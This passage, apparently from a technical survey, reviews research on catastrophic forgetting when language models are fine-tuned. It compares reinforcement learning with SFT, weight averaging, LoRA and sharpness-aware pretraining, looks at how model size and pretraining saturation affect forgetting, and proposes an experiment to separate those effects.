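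The weights seem to have contained the abilities to recognize species and to follow the prompt, so moving the weights partway back was enough for the model to use both together. This fits the earlier suggestion that averaging should help most with suppressed abilities. However, accuracy on the single-name prompts declined steadily as the share fell, and the best share varied by task. The study did not test whether a lower learning rate or a shorter run would have avoided the problem.

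### How much is left to remedy when models learn from their own answers

Reinforcement learning now makes up a large part of post-training, and it may cause less forgetting than SFT to begin with. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, both with SFT and with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the trade-off between new skill and older abilities for each method. Older abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved with GRPO, but they declined with SFT, most steeply when the models were trained on math.

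The team looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task:

average over new-task prompts of Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of an answer y before and after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In a small image classifier, this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it explained 71%. A developer can calculate it during training without data from old tasks.

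Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.4, answer B with probability 0.1 and wrong answers otherwise, and both A and B are correct. Keeping only its correct answers gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

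0.8 log(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2 / 0.1) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

No other distribution over correct answers has a smaller divergence. Training on an SFT dataset that always uses B would produce a divergence of log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for binary rewards, under assumptions that real networks don't strictly meet. Their proof uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor of forgetting, but that direction predicted forgetting in the classifier almost as well.

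Their experiments support the explanation. On chemistry, fine-tuning the model only on its own correct answers gave about the same trade-off as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models behaved like SFT. In the small classifier, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Training on a model's own answers does not always keep forgetting low, however. Lin and colleagues did this with rejection sampling, and their model still showed an alignment tax. One possible reason is that they kept only the best of 32 answers in each of ten rounds, and each round can shift the distribution by a KL divergence of up to log 32 − 31/32 ≈ 2.5 nats. Another is that a reward model's score can keep rising, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives no further training signal once every answer is right. RLHF may therefore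 cause more forgetting for averaging to repair than reinforcement learning on math does.

The link between divergence and forgetting is also weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but it reported a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues removed most of the forgetting from SFT by tuning the learning rate and batch size, so the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning may depend on how thoroughly researchers search those settings.

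Even so, most of the damage in current pipelines probably comes from SFT. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained checkpoints and found general abilities intact, while every SFT-based recipe lost 5 to 8 points. Reinforcement learning can still narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Shen and colleagues tested a model on 500 of the math problems it was training on and found that the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell during training. Replaying earlier examples reduced this decline and led to a better final model.

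### Averaging and LoRA on top of reinforcement learning

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CFA* that average scores have hidden serious forgetting after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on one task at a time: navigating a grid, answering medical questions about images, or solving visual puzzles. After the 4-billion-weight model trained on the medical questions with GRPO, its average on ten other tests rose from 60.1% to 61.3%, but its accuracy at counting objects fell from 85.5% to 73.1%. In the smallest model, the same training cut the counting score by 67% of its original value.

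Averaging the trained model with the original reduced forgetting compared with plain reinforcement learning but gave up some of the new skill. Its worst loss on any one test was still larger than that of CFA, the team's own method, which penalizes the model during training for changing its predictions on sequences of random tokens. Across three tasks and three model sizes, CFA never lost more than 9.1% of the original score on any of the ten tests. Of the other methods the team ran at every size, each one that learned the tasks well enough to compare lost at least 36% on some test.

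This is the most direct evidence on averaging after reinforcement learning, and it suggests that averaging moves a model along a trade-off curve that other methods can beat. This result may not carry over to text models. The four that Kumar and colleagues trained forgot far less, so averaging would have had less to recover.

The study provides little evidence about LoRA. With LoRA, the 4-billion-weight model kept nearly all its old abilities but barely learned the new ones. Its navigation score rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 93.4% under GRPO. The LoRA runs appear to have used supervised training. Thinking Machines Lab used LoRA in reinforcement learning but did not measure forgetting, so neither set of experiments tests whether LoRA reduces the forgetting that reinforcement learning causes.

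### What developers report doing

*Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes averaging with the base model as a common but less systematically studied way to recover lost skills. In technical reports from 2026, developers mostly give other reasons for averaging.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model made by equally averaging the weights of two post-trained experts. Its developers call merging a way to balance abilities rather than to improve all of them. Spherical interpolation performed similarly to averaging on one agent benchmark and worse on a function-calling test. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges specialist models, then trains the merged model on its own answers with the specialists as teachers. It warns that the merge is "not a guaranteed gain" and recommends checking beforehand whether merging brings the model closer to the specialists.

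Other developers average checkpoints at the end of pretraining to smooth out random variation. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, which gave a better model than any one of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes trying similar merges but releasing an unmerged checkpoint, because the merges raised some scores but lowered others.

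The closest match to Lin and colleagues' remedy comes from a very small model. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) averaged its SFT model with the base and released the version labeled α = 0.875. That version's mean score on six tests was 41.50%, compared with 41.41% for the base and 41.37% for the full SFT model. The paper acknowledges that the difference is too small to show a general benefit, and the version with α = 0.75 scored lower than both the base and the full SFT model. The paper used averaging as a low-compute safeguard against releasing a model worse than its base, and did not check how it affected instruction following.

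*FrogNano* (2026) used more training instead of averaging when a coding model began to forget during repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. The model had stopped solving some earlier tasks and rarely made several tool calls at once. Fine-tuning it on successful solutions from all rounds, with an earlier checkpoint as a reference, restored some of the parallel tool calls and cut the average number of steps per solution from 53.5 to 36.6. It also slightly reduced coding performance. Unlike averaging, this approach made it possible to choose which old behavior to restore, but it required another training run.

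## Do small or saturated models gain most?

Averaging, LoRA and low learning rates may help some models more than others. The likeliest candidates are small models and saturated ones, meaning models that developers have pretrained on an unusually large amount of text for their size. The idea that these models gain most from a remedy combines three claims:

- They forget more than other models after the same fine-tuning.
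- A remedy gives them back more points of lost ability.
- A remedy improves their trade-off curve more, so that they retain more at each level of new learning.

The three need not all be true together. Suppose a fragile model loses 20 points in fine-tuning and averaging restores 10, while a sturdier model loses 4 and averaging restores 2. The fragile model has gained more points from averaging. But if a lower learning rate would have prevented the same 10-point loss while the model learned just as much, averaging has not improved its trade-off curve.

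### What counts as saturated

Researchers usually measure saturation by the number of pretraining tokens per parameter (weight). *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives about 20 as the compute-optimal ratio, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of pretraining compute. Developers often train small models far beyond this ratio because small models are cheaper to run.

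| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 trillion | about 260 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 1 trillion | about 330 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | nearly 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | about 3,000 |

Marek and colleagues put the upper end of current practice at 60,000 training tokens per parameter. Lin and colleagues ran their main tests of averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B, and Biderman and colleagues tested LoRA on Llama-2-7B. Much of the evidence for the two remedies therefore comes from models that are only moderately saturated by current standards.

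Small size and saturation often go together. If a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text, the smaller one gets eight times as many tokens per parameter. Comparing the two can't show whether size or saturation caused a difference in how much they gain.

### More pretraining, then more forgetting

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took six checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining, an open model with about 1 billion weights, and instruction-tuned each one on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the model that scored best on AlpacaEval.

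Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

This result alone is fairly weak evidence. It comes from a single pretraining run, and only one of the six checkpoints lies beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, where the decline begins. The pretraining learning rate was also falling throughout, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as number of tokens.

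Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still decline with more training, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter at that size, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when the decline begins, the larger model would not reach that point until about 17.5 trillion tokens.

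The team then pretrained its own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. For the 30-million-parameter model, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, so the runs no longer differed in final learning rate.

In the simplest test, the researchers added random noise of the same size to each model's weights and measured how much worse the model then predicted ordinary web text. The damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. At first, longer pretraining still gave a better model after the noise, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity rose. Later, the extra damage outweighed the improvement, and this happened earlier in pretraining when the noise was larger.

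Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The weights moved about equally far regardless of pretraining length, so the extra forgetting came from greater sensitivity to weight changes rather than larger updates.

Developers normally tune the learning rate for each model, and a saturated model might do well with a lower one. Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best result on the new task, but longer pretraining still eventually worsened predictions of the old text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they highlight. On two of the six, it also worsened performance on the new task. A lower rate could delay the damage, but the model learned less.

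Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a stricter test, comparing forgetting at equal levels of new learning. They fine-tuned models with 60 million weights at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. For each model, they picked the run that forgot least among those that reached a set loss on the new data. On three of five datasets (code, music and math), even this run forgot more once ordinary pretraining had gone on long enough. So at least for small models and supervised fine-tuning, saturated models do forget more, and tuning the learning rate does not fully prevent it.

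Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, so the number of tokens may not itself be the cause. The controlled models all ended at the same learning rate, but longer runs spent more steps at low rates, so those experiments don't fully separate the effect of learning rate from that of token count.

### A theory of overtraining

Springer and colleagues also derived overtraining mathematically for a much simpler model, a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Write σ for the strength of a feature. Learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but it also gives later noise something new to disturb. With noise of size γ in a network of width d, learning the feature changes the loss after the noise by

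2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

If 2dγ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Long pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and eventually each new one raises the loss once the noise is added.

For fine-tuning, the theory includes a penalty of strength λ on moving away from the pretrained network. Suppose the old task needs a feature at strength σ_old and the new task needs it at σ_new. Fine-tuning then minimizes

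(σ − σ_new)² + λ(σ − σ_old)²

which gives

σ = (σ_new + λσ_old) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of the two strengths, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the new task. For example, a feature might need a strength of 1 for the old task and 3 for the new one. If pretraining stops before the model learns this feature, its strength stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, which adds 1 to the old task's loss.

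| Penalty λ | Share of new task | Final strength | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

With no penalty, learning the feature in pretraining raises the final loss on the old task from 1 to 4. At a penalty of λ = 1 it makes no difference, and at λ = 3 it lowers the loss, but the model learns the new task less well. According to the theorem, a stronger penalty generally delays the point at which further pretraining does harm, but it always reduces how much the model learns of the new task.

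Averaging the strengths before and after fine-tuning would give the same numbers as the penalty. In this theory, then, both methods can protect a saturated model, but neither has a better trade-off curve than the other. (Averaging the weights of the two layers separately gives slightly different results, because the network multiplies the layers together.)

### What the simple calculation predicts

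The simple calculation used earlier for averaging leads to a similar prediction. On a test that draws equally on old and new abilities, a full update that gains g and causes forgetting s has a net result of g − s. At the best mixing share, g/(g + s), the net result is g²/(g + s). The benefit of averaging is the difference:

g²/(g + s) − (g − s) = s²/(g + s)

A more sensitive model has a larger s for the same update.

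| Forgetting from full update | Net result without averaging | Best share | Net result at best share | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25g | 0.75g | 0.8 | 0.8g | 0.05g |
| g | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5g | 0.5g |
| 4g | −3g | 0.2 | 0.2g | 3.2g |

Averaging helps 64 times as much when forgetting is four times the gain as when it is a quarter of the gain. The calculation therefore predicts that sensitive models recover the most ability in absolute terms. They still end up with the worst results, because their best average keeps only 36% of the gain.

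The prediction applies to averaging and to any other method that shortens the update by the same amount. In this calculation, halving the update removes 75% of the forgetting and 25% of the gain whatever the value of s, so the tradeoff is no better for sensitive models. If a developer has already chosen a low learning rate because the model is sensitive, s may be small, with little forgetting left for averaging to undo.

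The prediction also assumes that forgetting grows with the square of the share of the weight change that is kept, and two experiments give conflicting evidence on this. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned three of their small models, pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, to sort news articles by topic. They then measured the loss on old text along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Toward the fine-tuned end, the loss was much higher than predicted from the curvature at the original weights. Moving back a little from the fine-tuned model would therefore remove more forgetting than calculated. If forgetting grew with the cube of the share, for example, a share of 0.8 would leave 51% of the forgetting rather than 64%.

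Watts and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned models on code. Predictions based on curvature usually overestimated forgetting, especially for heavily pretrained models. If forgetting grew with the share to the power of 1.5, a share of 0.8 would leave 72% of the forgetting, and averaging would help less than the calculation suggests. The experiments used different data and model sizes, and Watts and colleagues tested only complete updates, not averages. We can't yet say whether the calculation understates or overstates the benefit for a saturated model.

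### A full model or a fragile one?

Marek and colleagues suggest why remedies might help saturated models least. A language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. As pretraining uses up this capacity, the model increasingly has to overwrite stored information to learn anything new.

They pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, mostly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated. The lightly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily pretrained, or saturated, model improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the penalty just shifted the balance between the two. In a related experiment, small or heavily pretrained models under a strong penalty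 failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data.

This result counts against the claim that saturated models get the largest improvement in their trade-off curve. The remedy nearly eliminated the trade-off for the lightly pretrained model, but in the saturated model, gains on one side still came with losses on the other. The remedy was neither averaging nor LoRA, but if a model has no spare capacity, those methods should have the same problem, since neither adds weights to the finished model. LoRA also has a separate limit on how much the update can hold.

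Lack of capacity can't explain all the forgetting in saturated models, however. Watts and colleagues changed how they pretrained a model while keeping its size and the amount of text the same. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which at each step looks for

the smallest value, over weights θ, of the highest loss within a distance ρ of θ

SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This steers training toward weights that can change a little without raising the loss much, but it takes about twice as much compute per step.

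Fine-tuning an ordinary 60-million-parameter model on code, after pretraining on 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter), raised its loss on old text by about 0.5. The SAM model's loss rose by only about 0.1 at the same loss on the new data, which is 80% less forgetting. The advantage grew with the length of pretraining. SAM models had a similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning, but having learned less doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage, because they also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

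At 3,200 tokens per parameter, much of the forgetting could have been avoided without reducing how much the model learned, so the ordinary model was fragile rather than out of capacity. Marek and colleagues' saturated model was a tenth of the size and had five times as many tokens per parameter, so capacity may matter more for that model. Averaging and LoRA might help a fragile model, but neither team tested them on heavily saturated models.

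The SAM results partly carry over to a larger model. Watts and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the standard optimizer. After fine-tuning to equal loss on new data, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less on one math dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on the Tülu 3 instruction data. SAM did not reduce forgetting on music data.

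Flatter pretraining can also be combined with a remedy during fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, gave a better trade-off curve for a model pretrained with SAM than for one pretrained without it. This result does not show which model the penalty helped more.

### Does size matter by itself?

Studies that compare model sizes disagree about which models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that forgetting increased with size. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-tuned model, on five tasks in turn, from simplifying text to writing headlines. In the table, forgetting is the average percentage decline in MMLU accuracy over the five stages.

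| Model size | MMLU before | MMLU after all five tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. All four models ended close to that level. The smallest had started only 2.2 points above it and the largest 8.1, so the largest could lose more points, as Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The table is therefore weak evidence about how model size affects sensitivity to forgetting. On reading comprehension, forgetting did not rise steadily with size. It was 27.6% for the 3-billion-weight model and 26.8% for the largest. After training, the largest model still had the highest average score in all three groups of tests. All four sizes used the same learning rate, which may have suited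 some better than others.

The learning rate can change which model size forgets more. When Joshi and colleagues trained two Llama models on MMLU questions, the 8-billion-weight model forgot more than the 1-billion-weight one with the higher-rate settings but less with the lower-rate settings. The larger model therefore recovered more points from the switch to lower-rate settings.

Other results suggest that larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues measured slightly less forgetting after instruction tuning in the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model than in the 7-billion-weight one. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. But the larger models were also less saturated, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

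To isolate the effect of model size, Watts and colleagues held pretraining at about 800 tokens per parameter for models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, then fine-tuned each on code. The advantage of SAM was larger at 60 and 150 million parameters than at 20 million. Because SAM is applied during pretraining, this is only indirect evidence about methods applied during fine-tuning, but it gives no reason to think that small models gain most.

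Research on merging also suggests that small models don't gain most. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four sizes of Google's PaLM-2, from 1 to 64 billion weights, on eight kinds of task. They merged two to eight of the resulting experts and measured how much of each expert's performance the merged model kept. Larger models nearly always kept more. At 64 billion weights, merges of instruction-tuned models did almost as well as the separate experts, and plain averaging did about as well as more elaborate methods.

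Merged experts also kept much more of their performance when they were trained from an instruction-tuned model. At 8 billion parameters, merging two such experts kept 91% of their performance, compared with 66% for experts trained from the pretrained model. With eight experts, the figures were 86% and 39%.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that large models have far more weights than their fine-tuning data requires, so the experts' updates conflict less. If that also holds for averaging a model with its predecessor, larger models would lose less new learning for the same retention of earlier abilities. The study measured how much new skill survived merging, but it didn't measure how much forgetting merging reversed. The merged models generally beat the original model on tasks outside their training, but we can't tell how much ability merging restored without the separate experts' scores on those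 tasks.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that larger models merge better. With nine experts merged, the average loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. Part of this drop must come from larger models predicting text better even before merging. Larger models also needed fewer experts to come close to the lowest loss that merging could reach, which is stronger evidence that they merge better.

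The evidence on LoRA in small models is not encouraging either. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on math text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both, which is probably too low for LoRA. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, which tuned the rate for each method, also found that full fine-tuning generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on small GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were trained on only about 65 tokens per parameter and the 205-million-parameter model on about 150, so these results don't show whether LoRA helps when a model is heavily saturated.

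### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measures the trade-off curves of averaging, LoRA and well-tuned full fine-tuning across both model sizes and pretraining lengths. Springer and colleagues say that averaging with the original model might help against overtraining, but they tested neither this nor LoRA. Lin and colleagues tested averaging on models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, but these came from different families and were trained differently.

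A suitable experiment would vary size and saturation independently. Researchers could pretrain nine models, with 20, 60 and 150 million weights, each size on 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. All nine would follow the same learning-rate schedule, and a second set trained without the final decay would help separate the effect of the decay from that of the token count. The largest run would need 300 billion tokens, about 1.6 times the 192 billion that Watts and colleagues used.

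The researchers would then fine-tune each starting model fully at six learning rates and with LoRA at three ranks, using six learning rates per rank, for 24 runs per model and 216 in total. They would also average the weights of each fully fine-tuned model with those of its starting model in several proportions, which requires evaluation but no more training. They would then compare how much old ability the models kept under each method at equal levels of new learning.

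If saturated models gain most from averaging or LoRA, the gap between that method's curve and the curve for full fine-tuning should widen as the number of tokens per parameter rises. If the gap stays near zero, saturated models need shorter updates, but it doesn't matter how developers shorten them. If the gap changes with model size when the number of tokens per parameter is held fixed, then size matters by itself.

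Part of this may need no new training. Watts and colleagues ran more than 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on models of several sizes and pretraining lengths, at many learning rates. If they kept the weights, they could add the averaging curves by evaluating mixtures of models they already have. Preference training would still need separate runs, because all the saturation experiments described here used supervised fine-tuning.
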